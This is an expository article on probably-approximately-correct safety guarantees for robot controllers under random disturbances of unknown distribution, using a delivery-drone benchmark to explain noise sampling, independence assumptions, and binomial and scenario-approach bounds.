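# PAC safety guarantees for robots under unknown noise: how they are made and what they promise

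## What a PAC safety guarantee states

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") safety guarantee states how often a robot will finish its task safely under random disturbances whose probability distribution is unknown. An engineer records a finite number of disturbances, combines them with a model of the robot, and calculates a minimum success rate that holds with a stated confidence. For example, the result might be that, with 99.9% confidence, the controller will get the robot to its goal without a collision on at least 95% of missions. Researchers in control theory and formal verification (the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically) have found several ways to do this calculation.

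### A drone, a landing zone and some wind

The usual example is a delivery drone that must pass obstacles in gusty wind and reach a landing zone. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, describe its motion along one axis with two variables, the position p and the velocity v. The pair (p, v) is the drone's *state*. Time runs in steps numbered k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the state changes from one step to the next by this rule:

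p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k) + 0.5 u(k) + w₁(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k) + w₂(k)

Here u is the *control input*, in effect the acceleration that the rotors supply, and it must lie between −4 and 4 m/s². The terms w₁ and w₂ make up the *process noise*, the random push that gusts add at each step. If the drone starts at position 0 m with velocity 2 m/s, a control input of 1 m/s² in still air would bring it to position 2.5 m with velocity 3 m/s after one step. If a gust adds w₁ = −0.4 m and w₂ = −0.8 m/s, it ends up at 2.1 m with velocity 2.2 m/s.

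A *controller* is a rule that picks u from the current state and the step number. It can correct for a gust only one step later, once the gust has changed the position and velocity.

The mission is a *reach-avoid property*, which requires the drone to reach the goal region from a given starting state within K steps without entering an unsafe region on the way. K is the *horizon*. In their full benchmark, Badings and colleagues use one copy of the model for each of the three spatial dimensions, giving six state variables. The drone starts at rest at (−14, 6, −6) and has 64 steps to reach a box four units wide, centred at (13, 3, −5). The task is to find a controller that satisfies the reach-avoid property with probability at least 0.75.

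The guarantee concerns a probability of success because gusts are random, and in general no controller can ensure success on every flight. This probability is the long-run share of flights that satisfy the reach-avoid property for a given controller, starting point and kind of wind. If the exact distribution of the noise were known, computing that share would be only a numerical problem, though a hard one.

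### Bell curves and worst cases

In practice, nobody knows the exact distribution of the noise. The push on a drone depends on the weather, the surroundings and the airframe, and AIhub's *Developing safe controllers for autonomous systems under uncertainty* (2022) notes that wind strength may vary from day to day. An engineer can, however, collect a list of past pushes, measured in flight or produced by a simulator.

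The common shortcut is to assume that the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve fully described by its mean and standard deviation. Real gusts fit this assumption badly at the extremes. *On the statistics of wind gusts* analyses 275 hours of wind speeds from a mast near the German North Sea coast. A rise of 5.6 metres per second within four seconds, which is seven standard deviations, was about a million times as likely as under a Gaussian with the same spread. It happened about five times a day instead of once in 500 years. *Wind Energy and the Turbulent Nature of the Atmospheric Boundary Layer* (2012) reports a factor of ten million for changes of seven standard deviations over three seconds. Some of the excess in the North Sea data comes from pooling calm and windy hours. Among periods with similar mean wind speeds, the excess is smaller, but changes over a few seconds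 are still not Gaussian.

An error in the Gaussian assumption matters more when the claimed failure rate is very small. Suppose a drone withstands every gust below seven standard deviations and crashes at anything larger, and each flight has 64 steps. The Gaussian calculation gives one crash in about 12 billion flights. If such gusts are actually a million times more likely, the rate is one crash in about 12,000 flights. A claim of 95% success is far less sensitive, because a 5% failure rate over 64 steps corresponds to gusts of only a little over three standard deviations, where the Gaussian may be more accurate.

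Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, calls real winds "neither stationary nor Gaussian", but found in simulation that the realism of the training wind made little difference to how well learned controllers kept a racing-class quadrotor hovering. The available control force limited their performance. This result concerns how to train a controller and does not provide a crash probability.

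Huang also notes that the Dryden model, a standard way to simulate turbulence, is Gaussian, and *Distributionally Robust Density Control with Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2024) describes it the same way. Badings and colleagues, however, generate the gusts in their drone benchmark with a Dryden model and call the resulting noise non-Gaussian. Their theorem holds either way, because it does not use the shape of the distribution. But the benchmark is probably a weak test of how the method handles violent gusts like those in the North Sea data.

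The opposite strategy is to ignore probabilities and plan for the worst possible disturbance. Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, object that such plans are often overly conservative because they ignore how unlikely the extremes are. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, add that the worst-case problem may have no solution at all. For example, suppose the strongest possible gust changes the two-variable drone's velocity by 5 in one step, and the control input can undo at most 4. A worst-case analysis must allow for that gust at every step, always from the same side, which would make the drone drift off faster and faster whatever the controller did. The analysis then certifies nothing, even if ten such gusts in a row would not occur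 in a century.

The likelihood of gusts also affects which route is best. In simulations by Badings and colleagues, the drone took a short, narrow passage between obstacles when turbulence was weak and a longer route around them when it was strong. A planner that assumes too little wind sends the drone through the passage even in strong turbulence, while assuming the worst may prevent it from flying at all.

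### The guarantee as a formula

A PAC guarantee uses the samples directly and makes no guess about the shape of the distribution. Write N for the number of noise samples, η (eta) for the certified lower bound on the success probability, and 1 − α for the overall confidence. The guarantee is then

P^N[ Pr(mission succeeds) ≥ η ] ≥ 1 − α

The inner probability, Pr, is over the random gusts a drone meets on a future flight, once its controller is finished. The outer probability, P^N, is over the N wind samples used in the calculation. Measuring in a different week would have produced different samples, and so a different controller or bound. Samples from a calm week may make the wind look gentler than it is, and the calculated bound may then be too high. The formula guarantees that the probability of drawing samples that make the bound too high is at most α.

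If a thousand engineers each collected their own N samples of the same wind and ran the same calculation with η = 0.95 and α = 0.001, on average at most one of them would get a false bound, meaning that their controller would succeed on fewer than 95% of flights in the long run. The other engineers' controllers would succeed on at least 95%. The engineers couldn't tell from the calculation whose bound was false.

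The outer probability, 99.9%, describes how reliable the procedure is before anyone draws the samples. Once the samples are drawn, the controller has a definite but unknown success probability, and the claim that it is at least 0.95 is either true or false.

More samples can usually bring the certified bound closer to the true success probability, at a rate that depends on the statistical method. The bound can exceed that probability only if the sample is unlucky. More samples do not change the probability itself, so if the gap is too narrow for the robot to pass through reliably in the wind, only a better controller or a different route will help.

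### Two misreadings

The confidence level in a PAC guarantee is the confidence that the guaranteed success probability holds, so 95% confidence does not mean that 95% of flights are safe. In a satellite docking problem, Badings and colleagues set the overall confidence at 0.95, and with 3,200 noise samples the calculation guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.56. They had deliberately chosen strong noise, and the controller succeeded on 74% of simulated runs. Asking for 99.99% confidence would not have made the docking any safer. It would have lowered the guaranteed probability below 0.56, because the same samples support only a weaker claim at a higher confidence.

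The product of the confidence and the success bound, 0.999 × 0.95 ≈ 0.949, is a lower bound on the probability that a single drone flight succeeds, if an engineer collects fresh samples, always obtains a controller with a bound of 0.95, and flies it exactly once in wind independent of the samples. It does not bound the long-run success rate of a controller that is flown repeatedly. If a delivery company collects samples once and flies the resulting controller ten thousand times, all those flights depend on the same draw of samples. If the draw was good, the long-run success rate is at least 95%. If it was the one bad draw in a thousand, the rate could be 94% or 40%, and the guarantee gives no lower bound, however many times the drone flies.

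The word "always" in that calculation also matters because a procedure may refuse to certify. Wu and colleagues' definition allows for this by stating that, with confidence 1 − α over the samples, if the procedure accepts, then the system is safe with the stated probability. This limits wrong acceptances as a share of all attempts, not the share of issued certificates that are wrong. Suppose engineers submit 10,000 poor designs, each with its own samples, at α = 0.001. On average, up to ten may receive a false certificate. If only twenty certificates are issued in total, half could be false.

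### From learning theory to control

The phrase "probably approximately correct" (PAC) comes from machine learning theory, where Leslie Valiant introduced the PAC model in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) counts his paper among the founding works of computational learning theory, the study of what efficient algorithms can learn from examples. *Reasoning with random sets* (2024) defines a learning algorithm as PAC if, in the notation used here, with probability at least 1 − α it finds a model whose error is at most ε. "Probably" allows for the risk that the examples are unrepresentative, and "approximately" allows for the mistakes that remain even when they are typical. The drone's guarantee has the same form, with noise samples in place of training examples, failed missions in place of wrong predictions, and ε = 1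 − η as the allowed probability of failure.

Control theorists took up the idea in stages. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) cites a book on learning theory with applications to control systems, and work on designing robust controllers by statistical learning theory. PAC learning methods for Markov decision processes, models with a finite set of states in which each action has chance outcomes, go back at least to 2002. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) applied PAC learning in these models to control tasks written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on how a system behaves over time. *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Badings, Abate and colleagues, 2021) then treated robots with continuous positions and velocities and noise of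 unknown distribution, using a finite model with intervals for its probabilities. The most recent extension, *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026), removes the time limit. Its method certifies that a system stays in a safe set forever with probability at least 1 − ε, provided the disturbances range over the whole of a known, bounded set.

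The confidence in a PAC guarantee can refer to different sources of randomness. *Learning-enhanced robust controller synthesis with rigorous statistical and control-theoretic guarantees* (2021) points out that in randomized methods for robust control, it refers to random draws made by the algorithm. An engineer who doubts the result can draw again. When the samples come from flights in real wind, the confidence refers to the data, and drawing new samples requires more flights.

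### What the basic guarantee assumes

The theorem of Badings and colleagues holds for noise of almost any shape. Besides the assumptions in the table below, it requires only that the probability of landing exactly on the boundary of a region is zero. The paper states the first four assumptions, some of them in passing. The last is usually left unstated, because the mathematics takes the property as the engineer wrote it.

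| Assumption | What it means for the drone |
|---|---|
| Known model | Apart from the noise, the equations of motion and the numbers in them describe the drone exactly. |
| Observed state | The controller receives the true position and velocity at every step. |
| i.i.d. noise (independent and identically distributed) | Every push comes from the same distribution, and no push influences another. |
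| Unchanged distribution | The wind on later missions follows the distribution that produced the samples. |
| Correctly written property | The goal region, the unsafe region and the horizon match what a safe delivery requires. |

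## Collecting noise samples from a robot

A drone has no instrument that measures process noise directly, so engineers infer the noise by comparing where the drone went with where the equations of motion predicted it would go, or they generate it in a simulator. The theorem assumes that the resulting N samples are independent draws from the same noise distribution that will affect later flights. Whether that assumption holds depends on how the engineers collected the samples.

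### Subtracting the model's prediction

A flight log records the state and the control input at every step. Badings and colleagues point out that such trajectories are enough to infer the noise. The calculation is a subtraction:

w(k) = observed state at step k+1 − predicted state at step k+1

In the previous section's example, the model predicted 2.5 m and 3 m/s for a control input of 1 m/s². If the log shows 2.1 m and 2.2 m/s, the noise sample is (−0.4 m, −0.8 m/s). With one-second steps, an hour of flying gives 3,600 samples.

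Any error in the sensors or the model also ends up in the samples. The table shows how the same gust appears in three different logs.

| Situation | Predicted state | Logged state | Recovered "noise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate sensors, correct mass | 2.5 m, 3.0 m/s | 2.1 m, 2.2 m/s | −0.4 m, −0.8 m/s |
| Second position reading 0.3 m too high | 2.5 m, 3.0 m/s | 2.4 m, 2.2 m/s | −0.1 m, −0.8 m/s |
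| Drone 25% heavier than the model assumes | 2.5 m, 3.0 m/s | 2.0 m, 2.0 m/s | −0.5 m, −1.0 m/s |

A wrong reading affects two samples. The position error in the table raises one sample by 0.3 m and lowers the next by 0.3 m, because the next prediction starts from the same wrong position. Random sensor errors usually make the noise look larger than it is. If gusts change the velocity with a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s, and each velocity reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, the recovered noise has a standard deviation of 0.58 m/s, and a bound based on it will tend to be too cautious. But many logs store a smoothed estimate of the state instead of raw readings, and smoothing can flatten sharp gusts, which makes the wind look gentler than it was.

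The mass error is harder to handle because it depends on what the controller does. When the rotors supply enough force to accelerate the assumed mass at 1 m/s², the heavier drone accelerates at only 0.8 m/s². For an input u, the velocity sample is off by −0.2u. At the maximum input of 4 m/s², the error reaches 0.8 m/s, as much as the gust in the example. Samples from gentle flights, where u is near zero, would contain little of this error, but it would reach its full size when a controller brakes hard near obstacles. Badings and colleagues require the mass to be known exactly, and a later section covers methods that relax this requirement.

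### Logs, experiments and simulators

Flight logs record a real drone in real wind, but only in the places and weather in which somebody chose to fly. Operators ground their drones in strong wind, so the logs probably lack the strongest gusts, and a log that ends in a crash may be missing its last few seconds.

Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Stochastic Control*, suggests repeating a physical experiment with the same starting state and control inputs, so that any variation in the next state comes from the noise. This gives estimates of the noise's mean and covariance, though not its full distribution, without an exact model of the robot. But outdoors it may be hard to start twice from the same state. Other experiments measure the wind itself. Ghirardelli, Kral and colleagues (2024), in *SAMURAI-S*, hung a sonic anemometer, which measures wind with sound pulses, below a multi-rotor drone to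 get around the limits of instruments on masts. An engineer still needs an aerodynamic model to work out from such data how far the wind would push a delivery drone.

A simulator can produce any number of samples. Lavaei notes that methods requiring i.i.d. trajectories need a separate run for each sample, potentially millions of runs, so they are suitable mainly for simulators. But the guarantee then applies only to the simulated wind. The documentation for MathWorks' *Dryden Wind Turbulence Model (Continuous)*, a widely available gust simulator, lists terrain roughness, wind shear, the mean wind and the change of temperature with height among the factors the model omits. Several of these differ between an open field and a street of tall buildings.

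Engineers can also fit a simulator to flight data. MathWorks' *Simulate Wind Turbulence Using CETI Model* does this for a hovering quadrotor. The method uses the logged pitch rate and control signal to estimate the wind disturbance's strength at each frequency, then fits a filter that turns white noise into artificial wind with similar frequencies. The example uses simulated flights, but the same steps work on real logs. The fit preserves the average strength at each frequency. If the white noise is Gaussian, however, the artificial wind is Gaussian too, so it won't reproduce any excess of violent gusts in the logs.

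### Independence among samples and along a flight

The i.i.d. assumption requires two kinds of independence. The N samples must be independent of each other, because the statistical formulas count each one as new evidence. The pushes on a future flight must also be independent from one step to the next, because Badings and colleagues compute the controller from a finite model in which the probability of each move depends only on the drone's current region and the chosen action, not on the previous push. They state both requirements as a single assumption, which they call practically reasonable.

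An engineer can make the samples nearly independent by taking one reading a minute instead of one a second. But spacing out the readings doesn't change the wind on the next flight, where a gust that pushes the drone left in one second will probably still be pushing it left in the next.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a strong gust from the right at any step, and the drone can absorb one such gust but crashes after two in a row. If gusts are independent, the chance of strong gusts at two consecutive steps is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If a strong gust has a 60% chance of continuing into the next step, that chance is 3%, twelve times as high. A certificate that assumes independence would then be wrong even if the samples described the strength of single gusts perfectly.

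Correlation between gusts can also make crashes less likely. Suppose a single strong gust causes a crash, and each step has a 5% chance of one. If gusts are independent, a drone survives a ten-step flight with probability 0.95¹⁰, about 60%. If strong gusts come in clusters, the same number of them hits fewer flights, so more flights survive. Correlation is therefore most dangerous for a controller that handles one strong gust well but several in a row badly.

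The term "non-i.i.d." can be misleading in this literature. Lavaei uses it for readings taken within one run, which depend on each other because each state follows from the one before. Lavaei's method still assumes that the noise itself is i.i.d. from step to step, so it would not cover a drone in persistent gusts.

### The Dryden gust model

The Dryden model shows how large this dependence can be. It starts from white noise, in which successive values are independent, and passes it through a linear filter that blends each new value with earlier ones. Yeager (1998), in *Implementation and Testing of Turbulence Models for the F18-HARV Simulation*, derives the correlation between two gusts t seconds apart. For gusts along the direction of flight it is

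r(t) = e^(−t/τ), where τ = L/V

L is the scale length of the turbulence, roughly the size of its eddies, and V is the airspeed. A faster aircraft crosses each eddy in less time, so the gusts change more quickly. The correlation for sideways and vertical gusts has an extra factor, 1 − t/(2τ), which makes it fall faster.

The formula depends on treating turbulence as a pattern frozen in space that the aircraft flies through, so at zero airspeed τ would be infinite and a gust would never end. This is why the CETI example from MathWorks rules out the Dryden model for quadrotors that hover or fly slowly.

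Badings and colleagues nevertheless use Dryden gusts in their drone benchmark, with Python code that Bøhn and co-authors wrote for work on fixed-wing aircraft. Badings's public script for the 2022 conference version, *createTurbulenceSamples.py*, generates series of 1,000 one-second steps and keeps the last gust of each, storing 100,000 samples in total. Altitude is set to 20 and airspeed to 25, apparently in metres and metres per second. With the usual low-altitude formula for the scale length, the correlation time τ is about 4.6 seconds. Any correlation is negligible after 1,000 seconds, so the samples are practically independent.

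A drone flying through this turbulence would meet consecutive gusts, and their correlation along the direction of flight would be about 0.8 from one second to the next. The paper's simulations could not show the effect of this correlation, because the algorithm draws the noise independently at every step, as the theorem assumes.

The benchmark also merges every two steps into one, because a single control input cannot set both the position and the velocity. The merged noise contains the sum of two velocity pushes. If each push has standard deviation σ, the sum has a standard deviation of 1.41σ when the pushes are independent and 1.90σ, about a third more, when their correlation is 0.8. An engineer working from logs can capture this increase by predicting the state two steps ahead and subtracting the prediction from the logged state. The noise in consecutive merged steps would still be dependent.

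The airspeed does not fit the mission well either. The drone starts at rest and covers about 27 metres, while the gusts are those for an aircraft flying at 25 metres per second. None of this affects the theorem, but it is another reason to treat the benchmark as weak evidence about flight in turbulence.

### What a correlated series is worth

Taking consecutive readings from a log causes a different problem, because each reading largely repeats the one before. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring readings is r and it falls by the same factor with each further step. For estimating a mean, N readings then carry about as much information as

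N_eff = N(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent ones. N_eff is the *effective sample size*. With N = 3,200 and r = 0.9, it is 3,200 × 0.1/1.9, or about 168.

Yeager's simulations show the same loss. Each of ten runs produced 80,000 gust readings over 1,000 seconds, at an airspeed of 1,000 feet per second and with a gust standard deviation of about 5 feet per second. If the readings had been independent, the standard deviation of the ten run means would have been about 0.018 feet per second. It was 0.308, 17 times as much. The theoretical value for correlated gusts is 0.296, which corresponds to an effective sample size of about 286.

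The methods in the following sections mostly count how many samples land in a region, and for counts the loss in effective sample size can be somewhat smaller. In a Gaussian series with r = 0.9, 3,200 readings give about as precise an estimate of the share of positive gusts as 240 independent ones. Entering 3,200 therefore greatly overstates the evidence in the log, but entering 168 or 240 instead does not make the certificate valid, because the proof requires independence and the effective size is only an approximation.

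Wider spacing makes the samples less correlated, but it leaves fewer of them or requires longer flights. Readings 50 steps apart have a correlation of 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.005. Keeping every fiftieth reading reduces a log of 3,200 readings to 64 samples. Collecting 3,200 samples at that spacing, with one-second steps, would take about 44 hours of flying.

### Measured wind

Real wind varies in ways that a filter with fixed settings does not reproduce. The North Sea data contain about five extreme rises a day. If these were equally likely at any time, a one-hour log would have about a 19% chance of containing at least one. But they probably cluster in windy hours, so a typical log is even less likely to include any. Samples from an hour of calm flying may therefore pass every statistical test and still lack the events that matter most.

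Measured gusts also persist, which is why engineers model them with filters. The von Kármán model, an alternative to Dryden, fits measured gusts better but is harder to simulate exactly. For hovering drones, the CETI example uses a filter whose output has a correlation of 0.70 with its value one second earlier and 0.03 with its value ten seconds earlier. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any particular site, but they suggest that readings a second apart are far from independent even when the drone stays in one place.

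The noise distribution depends on place and time. Air near the ground responds to the heating and cooling of the surface within about an hour, and hills, trees and buildings add turbulence. Wind samples collected over a field on a sunny June afternoon come from a different distribution than the wind between buildings on a January night, and collecting more of them doesn't change that. Badings and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed noise distribution "may be a questionable assumption in practice". A later section covers changes after certification, but the data can already mix distributions if the log includes several kinds of weather.

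### Checks on the data

A reviewer who has the noise samples in their original order can test for dependence in a few minutes, usually by computing the *autocorrelation*, the correlation between each sample and the one a given number of steps later. For N independent samples, about 95% of the estimated values should lie within 2/√N of zero, or 0.035 for N = 3,200. Repeating the calculation with the absolute size of the gusts can reveal dependence that the first test misses, because gusts may change direction unpredictably while strong ones still follow strong ones.

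Checking the correlation only between neighbouring samples can mislead, because each sensor error pushes them in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the gust standard deviation is 0.4 m/s and the reading error is 0.3 m/s. If the true gust correlation is 0.9 from one step to the next, the recovered samples have a correlation of 0.16 at one step and 0.38 at two. A correlation that rises as the samples get further apart is a sign that sensor error is hiding persistent gusts.

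The reviewer should also plot the samples against the control input. With the wrong mass in the earlier example, the velocity samples would fall by 0.2 m/s for every extra 1 m/s² of input. A controller that reacts to the wind can also produce a slope when gusts persist, so a slope is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the mass is wrong.

Comparing days requires no model of the wind. The reviewer calculates each day's mean and spread and checks whether the days differ by more than independent sampling would allow, as Yeager's ten runs did. If they do, the effective number of samples may be closer to the number of days than to the number of readings. Passing these tests does not prove independence, and a log from a single day cannot show differences between days.

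### Remedies

One remedy is to treat a whole flight as a single sample. The engineer flies the mission N times with the finished controller and records only whether each flight succeeded. Gusts within a flight may depend on each other in any way, because the calculation doesn't divide the flight into steps. The flights must still be independent, and twenty flights on one unusually calm afternoon are not independent draws from a year's weather. The results also apply only to that controller, so the engineer must repeat the flights after a redesign.

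Another is to make the wind part of the state. If gusts follow a first-order pattern, the model gains the equation

wind(k+1) = r × wind(k) + z(k)

where z is the new, unpredictable part of each gust. With r = 0.9, a push of −0.8 m/s followed by one of −0.9 m/s gives z = −0.9 + 0.72 = −0.18 m/s. The z values can be independent even though the gusts are not. But the controller must now measure or estimate the wind in flight, and an error in r becomes an error in the model. The calculation also grows quickly. Badings and colleagues divide the drone's six-dimensional state space into 25,515 regions, and adding three wind variables with five levels each would multiply that by 125, to about 3.2 million. Their method could not handle the larger model in its present form anyway, because it requires control inputs that can steer every state variable, and no rotor command steers the wind.

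Engineers can also collect separate data for each class of weather. Suppose any strong gust causes a crash, half of all days have no strong gusts, and on the other half the chance of one is 0.2% per step. The pooled samples show a chance of 0.1% per step, which gives a 93.8% probability of success over 64 steps. That is close to the true average of 94.0% over all days, but on windy days only 88% of flights succeed. Separate certificates would show this difference and let the operator use a different controller on windy days, when, as AIhub notes, the best path can change. The operator must be able to tell the class before take-off, for example from a forecast, and the samples must be sorted by that same forecast rather than by the gusts the drone actually met, which nobody could know in advance.

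## Bounding one probability from a finite sample

Every certificate depends on estimates of unknown probabilities, such as the chance that a flight fails or that a gust carries the drone into a particular region. An engineer has only N independent samples to bound each probability with.

### Trials without a failure

The simplest case is a drone that completes N independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability were ε, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − ε)^N, and at any higher failure probability the chance would be lower. To claim with confidence 1 − α that the failure probability is at most ε, the engineer needs enough trials to make (1 − ε)^N no larger than α. Taking logarithms gives

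N ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the engineer needs 299 clean trials. The table gives the number of trials for other values of ε and α.

| Failure allowance ε | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 135 | 270 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 688 | 1,375 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 6,905 | 13,809 |
| 0.000001 | about 3.0 million | about 6.9 million | about 13.8 million |

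Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra trials because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Going from 95% to 99.9999% makes a false claim 50,000 times less likely and takes 4.6 times as many trials. Lowering the failure allowance ε adds trials much faster because N grows in proportion to 1/ε, so an allowance ten times smaller takes ten times as many trials. A paper that reports very high confidence may therefore rest on a modest amount of data, but certifying a very low failure rate requires a lot of data.

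A better analysis of the same pass-or-fail record cannot reduce these numbers. A drone that fails on exactly 1% of trials has a slightly more than 5% chance of passing 298 in a row, so 298 passes without a failure cannot rule out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence.

A failure during the trials does not make a claim impossible, but it raises the number needed. Write B(r, N, ε) for the chance of at most r failures in N trials when each trial fails with probability ε:

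B(r, N, ε) = Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to r

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N trials fail. This sum is the *binomial tail*, and with r = 0 it reduces to (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, a test needs 473 trials if it allows one failure and 628 if it allows two.

### The chance of landing in a region

Some methods divide the space of positions and velocities into regions and need the probability that the drone lands in a given region after one step. Suppose the controller aims for position 0 m, and the region runs from −1 m to 1 m. The engineer adds each noise sample to the target point and counts how many results fall inside the region (N_in) and outside it (N_out). The engineer can reuse the same N samples for every other target and region because the noise in this model does not depend on where the drone is.

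The fraction N_in/N estimates the true chance p, but it can be far off in a small sample. If all 100 samples land inside, the estimate is p = 1, which would mean the drone never misses. The engineer therefore needs an interval, calculated by a method that excludes the true p with probability at most β, the interval risk.

*Hoeffding's inequality* gives the simplest interval:

N_in/N ± √( ln(2/β) / (2N) )

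For N = 100 and β = 0.01, the margin is 0.163, so if all 100 samples land inside, p is at least 0.837. Hoeffding's margin is the same whatever the count, which makes it wider than necessary when p is near 0 or 1. It is wide enough for p = 0.5, where the count varies most between sets of samples, but when p is close to 1, almost every sample lands inside and the count hardly varies. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, point out that the inequality holds for any bounded random quantity, so methods designed for counts can improve on it.

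The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, published in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the value of p at which a count as high as the observed one would have a chance of only β/2:

B(N_out, N, 1 − p_low) = β/2

The upper end is the value of the probability at which a count at or below the observed one has probability β/2. If all 100 samples land inside and β = 0.01, the equation for the lower end becomes p_low^100 = 0.005, which gives p_low = 0.948. This is the formula for trials without a failure, solved for the probability instead of the number of trials. An engineer who needs only a lower bound can assign the whole risk of 0.01 to that end, which raises the bound to 0.955.

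Statisticians often call this interval "exact". Meggendorfer and colleagues find the name slightly misleading, because for many values of p the interval contains p more often than the stated confidence requires. For example, if the true p is 0.9, the interval's lower end exceeds p only when at least 98 of the 100 samples land inside. This has a 0.19% chance of happening, well below the permitted 0.5%. Because counts are whole numbers, the chance of error usually cannot reach the permitted limit exactly.

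The Wilson score interval with a continuity correction uses a bell-curve approximation, adjusted for whole-number counts. It is slightly narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval when about half the samples land inside, but wider when nearly all or nearly none do. With 100 of 100 samples inside, its lower end is 0.929.

### The scenario approach

The Clopper–Pearson calculation applies to a region chosen before anyone looks at the samples. Engineers often want to fit the region to the samples instead, for example by taking the smallest range that contains every recorded gust, and then ask how often a new gust will fall outside it. The *scenario approach* is a theory for this kind of question.

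*Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) describes the basic idea, which is to draw a set number of samples, called scenarios, and find the best solution that satisfies all of them. Suppose an engineer wants the smallest number x that is at least as large as every recorded gust. Each gust w_i imposes one *sampled constraint*, x ≥ w_i, so the solution is the largest recorded gust. The the probability that a new gust exceeds x is the solution's *violation probability*.

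Removing any gust except the largest leaves x unchanged, so the largest gust is the only *support constraint*, a constraint whose removal would change the solution. The theory requires the problem to be convex, which ensures that any mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. A convex problem with d adjustable numbers has at most d support constraints, however many samples there are. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) lists two further standard assumptions: a solution exists for every possible set of samples, and it is unique.

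The number of support constraints limits the chance that a new sample violates the solution. If we fit the solution to the first N of N + 1 independent samples and test it on the last, the last sample can violate it only if that sample would be a support constraint in the problem with all N + 1 samples. At most d of the N + 1 samples are support constraints, and each sample is equally likely to be the last, so the chance of a violation is at most d/(N + 1). For example, the chance that the next gust is larger than all of the previous 100 is 1/101.

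That figure is an average over all sets of samples, whereas a PAC guarantee has to limit the chance of drawing a bad set. Calafiore and Campi, in *Uncertain Convex Programs* (2005), obtained such a guarantee when N is at least d/(εα) − 1. With one adjustable number (d = 1), ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence (α = 0.05), this takes 1,999 samples. At 99.9999% confidence it takes about 100 million, because the required number grows in proportion to 1/α rather than its logarithm.

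Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008), found the best possible bound that covers all convex problems:

P^N[ violation probability > ε ] ≤ B(d − 1, N, ε)

The two sides are equal for problems that always have exactly d support constraints. With d = 1, the right-hand side is (1 − ε)^N, so the two sample counts fall to 299 and 1,375, the same as for trials without a failure. The smallest range containing all the gusts has two adjustable ends, so d = 2 and it needs 473 samples, the same as a test that tolerates one failure. Each additional adjustable number raises the required sample count by as much as tolerating one more failure does.

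A single freak gust can stretch the fitted range a long way. The engineer may prefer to discard a few samples and fit the rest, accepting a higher violation probability or collecting more data to make up for it. Later work by Campi and Garatti (2011) and by Calafiore (2010) covers r discarded samples with the bound

C(r + d − 1, r) × B(r + d − 1, N, ε)

Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2020), in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints*, removed the factor in front. The engineer solves the problem, discards the support constraints, and solves it again, removing d samples each time. If a problem has fewer than d support constraints, a fixed ordering of the samples decides which others to discard. The bound is then B(r + d − 1, N, ε), and it holds with equality for a class of problems that they describe. If we discard the smallest and largest gusts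 in the earlier example of estimating their range, the older bound requires 931 samples for ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, and the new one requires 773. The new theorem also drops the older one's requirement that the final solution violate every discarded sample.

When d = 1, the factor in front equals 1, so the two bounds are the same. The newer result is then useful for its equality, because an exact formula can bound a probability from below as well as from above.

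### Counting samples inside and outside

Badings and colleagues use this equality to bound the chance of landing in a fixed region. They scale the region about its centre by a factor λ, where λ = 1 leaves it unchanged, and find the smallest λ at which the scaled region contains all the samples. This is a scenario problem with one variable, λ. Discarding the outermost sample shrinks the scaled region until its boundary reaches the next outermost sample.

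For example, suppose five samples land at −1.6, −0.4, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.3 m, and the region runs from −1 m to 1 m. The first fit has λ = 1.6. Discarding the sample at −1.6 m reduces λ to 1.3, and then discarding the one at 1.3 m reduces it to 0.7. Two samples lie outside the original region, so the fitted region contains it after one discard and lies inside it after two. The true chance p must lie between the chances of landing in these two fitted regions, and the scenario formula bounds both.

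The engineer never has to solve the scenario problem, because the answer depends only on N, N_out and β:

B(N_out, N, 1 − p_low) = β/(2N)

1 − B(N_out − 1, N, 1 − p_high) = β/(2N)

If every sample lands outside, p_low is 0, and if every sample lands inside, p_high is 1. Badings and colleagues calculate the intervals for all possible counts in advance and look them up, which lets them handle models with hundreds of millions of transitions. With all 100 samples inside and β = 0.01, the first equation becomes p_low^100 = 0.00005, so p_low is 0.906.

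The table compares the three methods for N = 100 and β = 0.01.

| Method | 100 samples inside | 50 samples inside |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.837 to 1 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| Badings and colleagues | 0.906 to 1 | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.948 to 1 | 0.37 to 0.63 |

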